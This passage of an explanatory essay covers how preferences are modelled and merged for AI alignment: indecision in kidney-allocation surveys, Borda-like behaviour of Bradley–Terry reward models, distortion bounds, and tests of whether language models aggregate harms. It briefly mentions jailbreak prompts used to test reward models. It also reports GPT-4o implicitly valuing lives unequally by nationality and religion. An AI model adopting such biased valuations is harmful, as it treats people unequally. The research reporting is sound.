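A respondent who wavers between two patients may not want to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study in which 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 questions about who should get a kidney, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin 30% of the time.

Neither dropping the coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient reproduces the results of forced choice. When people had to choose, the less popular patient received 17% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share was 11% after dropping the coin flips and 23% after splitting them. Evidently, people who would prefer a coin still favour the more popular patient when forced to choose, but less strongly than people who are happy to choose.

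These leanings can distort the weights. McElfresh and colleagues report that when one patient has three drinks a week and an otherwise identical patient has four, people who must choose overwhelmingly favour the one who drinks less, but most would flip a coin if they could. Suppose 90% of forced answers favour the lighter drinker, and 75% favour a patient with one more dependant when all else is equal. The Bradley–Terry weights are then 2.2 for one fewer drink a week and 1.1 for one more dependant. One fewer drink therefore counts as much as two more dependants in the model, although most respondents thought the difference in drinking too trivial to decide between the patients.

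In a larger study, the researchers compared several explanations for why people choose the coin. Each answer gets a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to three answers, turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest version, the score for choosing patient X is X's value minus Y's, the score for choosing Y is the reverse, and the coin's score is fixed. If the coin's score is 1, the probability of choosing it is 58% when the patients' values are equal and 27% when they differ by 2.

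The researchers fitted each model to 20 answers from each person and tested it on 20 more. This table covers the 106 people who used the coin at least once.

| People toss a coin when | People for whom this model predicted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' values are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high value | 22 |
| The patients' values are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low value | 8 |
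| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network did best for 30 of the others, but its median result on new answers was slightly worse than random guessing. The standard Bradley–Terry approach, which has no special account of indecision, did best for only five. So near-equality explains some refusals to choose but not others. The model in the last row comes closest to representing incomparability, and its failure counts against the idea that people refuse whenever the considerations conflict. But the model is a demanding version of that idea, since it predicts indecision even if one patient is far better on two features and barely worse on a third.

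Four of the five models calculate a patient's value as a weighted sum. The model in the last row instead values each feature separately and scores a patient by the feature on which that patient compares worst with the rival. It also makes a different assumption about when people toss a coin, so its poor results can't be attributed to the lack of a sum alone. Among people who had to choose, the two models based on differences in value also beat the standard one. That may be partly an artefact of the limits on the weights. The researchers kept every weight between −1 and 1, and both models effectively double the difference before turning it into a probability, which made it easier for them to predict confident choices.

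### Rules first, then a sum

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to model what the interviewees described. In the model's first stage, an editing rule transforms each feature. The rule might ignore small values, record only whether a patient has any dependants, or make each extra year of life count for less than the one before. The second stage combines the edited features and compares the patients.

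They derive this structure from five axioms about the probability of choosing one patient over another.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | It makes no difference which patient comes first in the question |
| Weak transitivity | The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C, without sudden jumps |
| Codomain span | For every patient and every probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival whom that patient would beat with that probability |
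| Noninteractive compositionality | The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same, but only for features outside a chosen set that provides the context |

Complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span together imply that each patient has a single score and that the choice depends only on the gap between scores. Noninteractive compositionality then makes the score a sum of contributions, one from each feature. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds multiply. For example, if an extra dependant alone would make a patient a 2-to-1 favourite over an otherwise identical rival, and five extra years alone would make the patient a 3-to-1 favourite, then both together must make the patient a 6-to-1 favourite.

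Under the conditional axiom, the score is still a sum, but a feature's contribution can depend on the context. For example, years of life could count for more when a patient has no dependants. Neither version requires contributions to be linear. The fixed exchange rate in the example of X and Y comes from linearity, which Cousins and colleagues treat as a further assumption that suits only some situations.

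The authors describe their axioms as weaker than the classical ones and say that weak transitivity does not presuppose a single hidden utility. That is true of weak transitivity alone, but their theorem shows that it implies such a utility when combined with the other two axioms. The model therefore excludes the rule that produced the cycle of Dee, Eli and Fay, although an interviewee described a rule of that kind. The authors accept that people sometimes violate transitivity, but say that the axioms describe how a person would ideally decide.

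To test the model, they used answers from 15 people in the first of the two stability studies and 40 in the second. They also simulated five deciders who follow rules taken from the interviews. One of these gives a patient a point for having any dependants, a point for having waited more than six years and a point for gaining more life than the other patient would, then adds random noise. For each decider, real or simulated, they fitted every model to 70% of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

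| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the plain weighted sum is practically as accurate as the two-stage model, since accuracy varies by five or six points from one person to the next. The two-stage model is clearly more accurate only for the simulated deciders, which the researchers designed to use the rules in question. Even there, it did not beat its rivals on the decider that counts how many features favour each patient. That rule ignores how far ahead a patient is on each feature, and a sum of separately edited features cannot always reproduce it.

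The first study was also a weak test of the weighted sum, because each feature had only three values. A patient had zero, one or two dependants, for example, so a straight line could misplace only the middle value.

### When the wrong account predicts well

A designer might reply that the model only has to get the choices right, however people arrive at them. The accuracy figures support this. On the repeated questions, people gave their usual answer 96% of the time in the first study and 93% in the second, so a model that predicts 90% of answers may have little room to improve. In some systems, even the weights hardly matter. When Freedman and colleagues simulated a kidney exchange that used respondents' scores to break ties, the exact scores made little difference as long as the patient profiles stayed in the same order.

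The reply is weaker when a system meets patients unlike those in the survey. Suppose the survey includes only patients with zero, one or two dependants. The person who gives 3 points for having any dependants and 0.5 for each year of life would give these patients 0, 3 and 3 points for dependants, and the straight line that best fits those points rises by 1.5 per dependant. Within the survey, the line's error in the difference between two patients is at most 1.5 points, or three years of life, so it predicts the wrong choice only when the rest of the comparison is fairly close. But if the system compares a patient who has six dependants with a patient who has one, the line gives the first patient 7.5 extra points, worth 15 years of life, when the person would give none.

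Random testing within the survey's range would not reveal this error. The error would always favour patients with large families over those with small ones, so a model could do well on average and still be consistently biased against patients with small families.

Cousins and colleagues grant that prediction may be enough for something like online recommendations. They think kidney allocation is different because there are no correct answers to check the model against, so people have to judge whether its way of deciding is acceptable. One person interviewed by Keswani and colleagues worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently.

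A more flexible model does not automatically meet that demand. For one participant in the first study, the two-stage model predicted 78% of answers and the weighted sum 76%. Its curves suggest that the first dependant mattered far more to this person than the second, and that years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants. The curves are easy to read, but like the weights, they are inferred from the person's choices, and different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices. The stability studies did not ask participants to explain their answers, so nobody has checked whether this person would recognise the rule.

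## Merging respondents who disagree

When respondents favour different patients, someone has to merge their views before a hospital can use them to decide who gets a kidney, even if each respondent has been modelled perfectly. Chatbot developers often merge views without choosing a method. They fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and the fitting procedure determines how disagreements are resolved.

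### The voting rule inside the Bradley–Terry model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's comparisons puts the options in the same order as the *Borda count*, which ranks them by average win rate. Suppose 60% of respondents rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each row of the table gives the share of respondents who prefer one option to each of the others.

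| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0.00 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but everyone prefers B to C, which gives B the highest total. The fitted score therefore puts B first.

The proof has three steps:

1. If we raise one option's score slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the option's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the best fit no small change helps, so every option's predicted total equals its actual total.
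2. Count a comparison of an option with itself as half a win. Every option then faces the same set of rivals, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more wins for an option with a higher score.
3. So the option with more actual wins must have the higher score.

In the example, the fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, 78% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C. The true figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. The model gets every percentage wrong, but its predicted wins still add up to the true totals of 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B.

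B is not obviously a bad choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options that a narrow majority supports. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Later training can also greatly increase B's small lead. With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give A and B ends up choosing B over A about 95% of the time.

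### How the data can change the winner

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of options is compared equally often, and that each option has its own freely adjustable score. Developers rarely meet all three conditions.

If some replies appear in the data more often than others, wins against the common replies count for more. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, in which the developer draws the two replies in each pair independently. Suppose eight in ten comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other two pairs makes up one in ten. A now has the highest fitted score, 0.29 above B, even though the respondents' preferences are the same as before.

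The ranking also shows menu dependence. If respondents compare only A and B, A wins by 60% to 40%, but adding C puts B in front. C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake, since both groups rank it directly below B. This matters for chatbots because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that people choose almost at random between near-copies, but here everyone prefers the version without the mistake. B would still come first with a weight of one half for A and one quarter each for B and C.

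Many developers collect several people's answers to each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. This can reverse the result, even though it looks like data cleaning. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority vote. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can also reward respondents for misreporting their preferences. In the example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins.

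The third condition fails because a real reward model calculates every score from the same weights, so changing one reply's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can violate even unanimity. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can result in a higher score for a reply that every respondent considers worse, because getting that comparison wrong lets the model fit others better. Later work extended the result to richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes giving each option its own correction, with the corrections kept as small as possible while restoring basic properties like unanimity.

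### The same choices, opposite stakes

Comparisons record which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. Here, a person's utility for an option is how satisfied they would be with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both cases in this table fit the rankings in the example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** the 60% group | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| **Case 1:** the 40% group | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
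| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| **Case 2:** the 60% group | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Case 2:** the 40% group | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average utility | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

In case 1, the larger group barely minds getting B, and B has the higher average utility. In case 2, the larger group strongly prefers A and the smaller group hardly minds getting A, so A has the higher average. If everyone picks the option they prefer, the two cases produce identical data, and the Borda count chooses B in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank options by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

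They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The information annoys them slightly but greatly helps the minority who need it. Training on all the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's position in that person's ranking, so intense preferences lose much of their influence. This can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

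Averaging utilities also requires a common scale across people. Multiplying all of one respondent's utilities by ten would not change which options they prefer, but it would give them ten times the influence on the average. Researchers can set the scale in several ways, each of which favours some respondents over others. If they infer strength of preference from how consistently a person chooses, careful respondents will seem to care more than careless ones. Averaging fitted weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for driving dilemmas, has a similar effect, because consistent answers lead to larger weights. If researchers ask what people would pay, as Whitfill and Slocum did, rich respondents can offer more than poor ones even when they care less about the improvement.

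### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a training method can serve its users. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility any system could achieve, divided by the average utility of the system the method produces, for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users can end up with half the average utility they could have had.

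The model assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The log-odds of a person choosing one reply over another are k times the difference between that person's utilities for the two, and the model uses the same k for everyone. If a person picks a reply worth 0 over a reply worth 1 only 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. The model covers a single prompt, lets each reply's score vary freely, and assumes a very large number of comparisons.

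Inconsistency is useful here because people waver more between replies they value almost equally. But the formula flattens out for large differences, so it understates how much the most affected people care. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from a special reply and 0 from any other, while the remaining 81% get 0 from the special reply and 0.1 from any other. With k at 4.6, the minority choose the special reply 99% of the time and the majority choose it 39% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons. The other replies also tie with each other. The special reply has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but a developer with one anonymous comparison per user sees a roughly even split for every pair. If there are many replies, the developer will almost certainly miss the best one.

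Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

which is about 2.34 when k is 4.6. They then compare this limit with standard training, which uses a reward model, and with two alternatives. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, and in this setting it gives the same result as standard training. *Nash learning* predicts how often people would prefer one reply to another, and trains the chatbot so that no rival system's replies would beat its own more than half the time.

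| Method | Distortion if the chatbot can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training and direct preference optimisation | At least about k when k is large; never more than the square of the limit (5.5 when k is 4.6) | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | Equal to the limit | Equal to the limit |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the chatbot tends to write. The proof uses three replies, called here popular, decent and niche. For 95% of users, the popular reply is worth 1, the decent one 0.22 and the niche one 0. The other 5% value only the niche reply, at 1. About 70% of users would choose the decent reply over the niche one. But suppose the popular reply appears in the data about 100 times as often as either of the others. Users then compare the other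 two almost always with the popular reply, and they choose the niche reply in 5.9% of those comparisons and the decent reply in 5.0%. The niche reply therefore gets a higher score than the decent one.

This does no harm if the chatbot can switch to the popular reply. But if the starting model almost never writes that reply, and training must keep the chatbot close to the starting model, training mostly moves the chatbot from the decent reply to the niche one. Average utility is then about 0.05, when it could have been 0.21. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training has no upper limit if the developer does not draw the two replies in each pair independently.

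In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the original paper, defend standard training. They analyse a version that caps the fitted scores and show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between how often replies appear in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces them, not from disagreement among users. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to k times B, where B limits the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between those two frequencies. If the frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for Nash learning. In a summary for non-specialists, they conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make standard training break down.

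Under this reply, the most alarming result no longer applies to developers who collect comparisons of their own model's outputs. The reply is less reassuring for developers who reuse comparisons of another model's outputs, because the mismatch could be large. Neither paper shows that ordinary populations come close to the worst case. Both judge methods by average utility, which can be high even when one group fares badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether a method can match the best guarantee for many overlapping groups of users at once, without needing far more data.

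### Majorities and lotteries

Some designers prefer to follow the majority. In the 60–40 example, a majority-based rule and Nash learning would both choose A. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so a developer can choose a rule deliberately and still train a single reward model. The loss matches the rule exactly only if the model is flexible enough to represent the ranking that the rule selects.

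Majority preferences can also contradict each other. Suppose 40% of respondents rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each respondent's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of respondents grows. That can't be true of every population, because in the 60–40 example a majority prefers A to each alternative however many people take part.

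Nash learning handles a cycle by randomising. Here it gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and no single reply beats this mixture more than half the time. The underlying rule, *maximal lotteries*, long predates chatbots. The Borda count would choose B, which the lottery picks least often.

Another lottery, known as random dictatorship, picks one respondent at random and follows that person's first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a method that gives nobody a reason to lie. In the 60–40 example, it chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, in proportion to the size of each group. But it never chooses a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if everyone ranks it a close second. Under either kind of lottery, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which is easier to accept when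 they ask for a short story than when they ask who should receive a kidney.

### Putting the worst-off group first

A designer can instead choose the option whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. In case 1 of the table of utilities, that option is B, which gives its less satisfied group 0.9, while A and C each leave a group with 0. In case 2 it is A, whose lowest utility is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for B. Researchers have developed a version for chatbots that sorts respondents into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and raises the lowest group score.

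The rule ignores how many people are in each group. Suppose one option gives 99% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0.2, while another gives everyone 0.3. The rule selects the second option, although its average utility is 0.3 and the first option's is 0.99. The result also depends on how the researchers draw the groups, since splitting off a small, unhappy minority can change which option is selected.

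A milder rule multiplies people's utilities together. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first reply and 3 for the second. One comparison per person is not enough to apply this rule, because the votes split evenly both when nobody cares which reply is chosen and when each reply is strongly preferred by half the population. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

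### Keeping respondents separate

A developer can postpone merging people who disagree by training several models. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into clusters and train a separate policy for each. All the clusters share one measure of how well an action serves each value, but they weight the values differently. The method therefore assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and that each person's overall judgement is a weighted sum. The researchers tested it in simulated environments. They say that more clusters represent individuals more accurately but may differ too little to be worth separating.

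Separate models suit a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, although Halpern and colleagues note a concern that this may reinforce what each user already thinks. A car or a kidney programme still has to make one decision for everybody. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that could make such decisions openly. It learns a reward model for each respondent from a small set of shared components, then uses a voting rule to pick the winner. The voting rule is separate, so the designer can replace it without retraining the rest of the system, and everyone can at least see which rule is in use.

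Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model but train it to give each reply a range of scores, which is wide where the training data conflict. They tested this on the Anthropic dataset that mixes ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, using *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The better of the researchers' two models did so for 13% when they ranked replies by the bottom of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. Ranking by the bottom of the range resembles putting the worst-off group first, and it works even if nobody recorded which rater gave which answer.

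### The case for averaging

If respondents share the same values and their answers differ only through random error, averaging removes the error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result. If people's departures from the average utility have the same distribution for every option and are independent across options, the fitted scores rank options by average utility, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other content.

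The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities even when people truly disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents his 1955 theorem as resting on three assumptions. Each person's choices between risky prospects follow the standard axioms of rational choice. Society's choices follow the same axioms and treat everyone alike. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities, which gives the same ranking as the average.

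The theorem supports averaging utilities, whereas a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks options by their win rates. The theorem also relies on a common scale, because treating everyone alike means little unless people's utilities can be compared. Some respondents, such as those who give lives lexical priority over minor ailments, do not have utilities of the required kind.

Dilemma responses also fit Harsanyi's argument poorly. The argument is most persuasive when the people whose utilities we add up will live with the result, but visitors to the Moral Machine judge what should happen to strangers. They lose very little if the car does not follow their judgement, however strongly they feel. A designer could reasonably conclude that moral opinions should count equally, whatever their strength, as votes do in an election. This would support a voting rule, possibly the Borda count, but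 the designer would still have to decide which options appear on the ballot and how often respondents compare each pair.

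## Testing whether a model adds up harms across people

Although a designer can choose the rule for merging respondents' answers, nobody chooses how a trained network combines harms to the people within one option. Researchers have to find out by varying the groups in dilemmas and seeing how the network's answers change. Three tests do this. They all use rescue cases because language models, like people, often refuse to kill one person to save several, and that refusal would hide how they weigh the numbers.

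### Raising the number of minor harms

In one test, a model must choose between saving one dying person and curing n people of a headache, with n rising from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand. If the model switches to curing the headaches at some point, it lets many small harms outweigh a death. If it never switches, the result is ambiguous, because it might still switch at a higher number, such as ten million.

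A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so we learn more from how often it picks the headaches than from its most common answer. Suppose it picks them 1.8% of the time for ten people, 4.7% for a thousand and 11.9% for a hundred thousand. The log-odds are −4, −3 and −2, so each hundredfold increase adds 1. If the trend continues, the model will pick the headaches half the time at a billion people. But the three results are also consistent with log-odds that level off at −1.5, in which case the model would pick the headaches less than half the time no matter how many people had them.

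Using larger numbers doesn't settle whether a model adds up harms. A researcher can ask about 10^30 people, but that many people could never exist, and the model may have learned nothing useful about such a number. The researcher could instead ask whether any number would be enough, as Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked members of the British public. But a chatbot might repeat an opinion that is common in its training text, then decide differently when choosing between actual groups.

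A better test varies the harm as well as the number of people. Suppose a model saves two people's arms over one life, but saves one life over a million people's fingers. If every harm has a fixed weight, an arm must be worth more than half a life and a finger less than a millionth of one, so one arm outweighs half a million fingers. The researcher can then ask the model to choose between one person's arm and ten people's fingers. If it saves the fingers, no fixed weights fit its answers. A limited set of questions can therefore refute full aggregation, although it can't prove that the model would save the life however many fingers were at stake.

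### Adding the same person to different groups

Another test measures how much one more person adds to the score. Suppose everyone in two groups will die without help, and the model saves two people over one 69% of the time (log-odds of 0.8). If the score is a plain sum, one more person always adds 0.8, so the model would also save five people over four 69% of the time. If the score is instead a constant times the logarithm of the number of people, the constant is 0.8 / ln 2, or about 1.15. The log-odds for five against four are then 1.15 × ln(5/4), or about 0.26, so the model would save the larger group only 56% of the time.

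Five against four can't distinguish a plain sum from a fixed bonus for the larger group, so the researcher also needs a comparison with a wider margin. These are the log-odds of saving the larger group:

| Rule | Two against one | Five against four | Five against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Logarithm of the number | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.86 |
| Fixed bonus for the larger group | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

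A model that follows the logarithmic rule may still be adding up harms across people. The logarithm of a total rises whenever the total does, so the model always favours the larger group, but it answers less consistently when the ratio of the group sizes is close to 1. Log-odds depend on both what a model adds up and how reliably it answers.

A researcher can avoid this problem by looking only at which group the model chooses to save. On the severity scale used earlier, a death is 100, a lost arm 60 and a lost finger 35. The model first chooses between saving one person's arm and saving one finger for each of three people. The researcher then adds one dying person to each group, and the model chooses again.

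| Rule | One arm or three fingers | With a dying person added to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Fingers | Fingers |
| Limited aggregation, with the half rule | Fingers | Arm |
| Harms of 50 or more have lexical priority | Arm | Arm |

Under limited aggregation, the fingers count at first, because 35 is more than half of 60, and their total of 105 beats 60. Once someone on the other side is dying, the fingers are too minor to count. The arm still counts, so its side wins by 160 to 100. A model that adds a fixed amount for each person can't switch like this, because the two new people add the same amount to each side. Taking the logarithm of each total doesn't change this.

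### Looking for cycles

The remaining test looks for the cycle that limited aggregation produces: preventing the loss of ten arms is chosen over preventing one death, saving ten thousand fingers over saving ten arms, and preventing one death over saving ten thousand fingers. The researcher has to examine the individual choices, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted evenly to all three comparisons would give the options equal scores, as it did for the kidney patients Ann, Ben and Cal. Those scores would suggest that the AI was indifferent between the options even if it chose consistently in each comparison.

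Careless answers can also produce cycles. If a model answers three comparisons at random, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so one will appear 25% of the time. But random cycles run equally often in both directions, while limited aggregation predicts only one direction. Repeating the questions with the options in both orders will show whether the pattern is stable. If no cycle appears, the model may be adding up harms or using a fixed threshold, since both rules give consistent rankings.

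### Delphi and the trolley

Delphi was an early attempt to train a language model directly on moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021. Its training data included 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compiled from five existing datasets. A user typed in an action, and Delphi returned a short comment with one of three labels: good, bad or discretionary.

Delphi's developers reported that it rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that this comparison doesn't show which moral principles Delphi had learned. Someone who thinks both acts are wrong can still think that killing four people is worse.

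In the trolley problem, a runaway streetcar will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Delphi called diverting it "ok". When the only way to stop the streetcar was to push a large man off a bridge, Delphi answered "not ok". In eight further stories, it also judged it wrong to sacrifice one person for the others. It judged it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, but it labeled refusing to torture only as discretionary.

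These answers depend heavily on how someone comes to be harmed. Fraser and colleagues wanted to know which moral theories Delphi resembled, so they did not vary only the number of people in a single story. Delphi's format would also have limited such a test. Its label could change from bad to good as a group grew, but if Delphi labeled both two against one and five against four "good", we could not tell from the labels how much an extra person added.

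Small changes in wording could also affect a model's answers. Delphi disagreed both that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and that such an action may be wrong. If its answer changed between 999 headaches and 1,000, the cause might be the wording rather than the extra headache.

Newer systems show much the same contrast as the one between the two streetcar cases. *CORDA* (2026) tests ten language models on moral dilemmas. All ten divert the trolley in over 90% of runs, but when the choice is between killing one healthy patient and letting five others die, the models let the five die. Both cases weigh five lives against one, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference, but the models could still be adding up harms if they also count a large penalty for killing someone directly. A test of aggregation should therefore use choices about whom to rescue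 that involve no killing.

### How 23 language models ranked 500 outcomes

In a much larger study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single set of scores can describe a language model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each pair, they asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

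They usually asked each question ten times in each order. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they compared only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that had close scores or had rarely come up. They then fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has a typical value, m, and its own variance, v:

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

Under this formula, the outcome with the higher typical value is chosen more than half the time whatever the variances, so the formula can't represent a cycle either. It predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger language models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles directly, by drawing sets of three outcomes at random. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would give.

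This is good evidence that large models answer consistently across a mixed collection of outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that they add up harms, because a random set of three outcomes will almost never contain the groups needed to test that. If 30 of the 500 outcomes described groups of people with different kinds of injuries, those 30 would form 4,060 of the roughly 20.7 million possible sets of three. Even if every one of those 4,060 sets produced a cycle, the overall rate would be only 0.02%.

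When forced to choose between two outcomes, some models always picked "A", or always picked "B", regardless of the order in which the outcomes appeared. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, although it reliably chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a constant letter to express indifference. They average the results from the two orders, which counts such answers as an even split, and report that the resulting scores predict other choices markedly better. But a model that couldn't compare one death with a million headaches might also pick the same letter each time, and averaging would record the two outcomes as equal.

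### A curve that always gives an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues also varied quantities. They asked about different numbers of lives saved in various countries, for example, and about different amounts of well-being for particular people and AI systems. For each good, they fitted the curve

score of N units = a × ln(N) + b

where a sets how steeply the score rises and b is the score of one unit. Then they calculated how many units of one good match a given amount of another. In GPT-4o's case, about ten American lives matched one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives matched the life of one atheist.

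A rising logarithmic curve guarantees that such a number exists. To find the quantity that reaches any target score T, we set a × ln(N) + b equal to T and solve for N:

N = exp((T − b) / a)

A logarithmic curve, a × ln(N) + b, reaches any target score at some finite N if a is greater than zero. Suppose saving one life scores 1, and researchers have scores for curing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 headaches. In this example, N is the number of headaches cured and the logarithmic curve is 0.1 × ln(N) − 2. The other curve, −2 / N^0.06, rises towards 0 but never reaches it, so it never reaches the score for saving a life.

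| Headaches cured | Logarithmic curve | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 10 | −1.77 | −1.74 |
| 100 | −1.54 | −1.52 |
| 1,000 | −1.31 | −1.32 |
| Number that matches one life | About 11 trillion | None |

The curves differ by less than 0.03 at every number the researchers tested, but only the logarithmic curve lets enough headaches outweigh a life. Choosing that curve therefore assumes the answer to the question the test was supposed to settle. The 11 trillion figure comes entirely from extending the curve far beyond the data.

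Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the curve fitted and dropped any good with a mean squared error above 0.05. This check can't detect a ceiling like the one in the table, because the mean squared difference between the two curves is below 0.001. It could also remove informative cases. If a model ignored a harm until the number of victims reached some threshold and then gave it great weight, its scores would jump, and the good might be dropped because the curve fitted poorly.

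The logarithm also makes exchange rates look dramatic. A rate of ten lives to one can reflect either a mild preference or a nearly fixed one. If two goods have curves with the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(gap / a), where the gap is the difference between their scores at equal quantities. With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. If the variances of the two outcomes add up to 1, the model would choose the favoured group over an equally large rival group 68% of the time. With a slope of 1, the same rate needs a gap of 2.3, and the model would choose the favoured group 99% of the time.

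These preferences may not even be about the lives alone. The question was about the state of the world that each description implied, and news that many people in a country have been saved might also suggest something about its hospitals.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues found that their scores changed little when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put unrelated code before them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested a larger change. They had models make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared every pair of 50 outcomes in these four contexts and in a neutral one with no writing task. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

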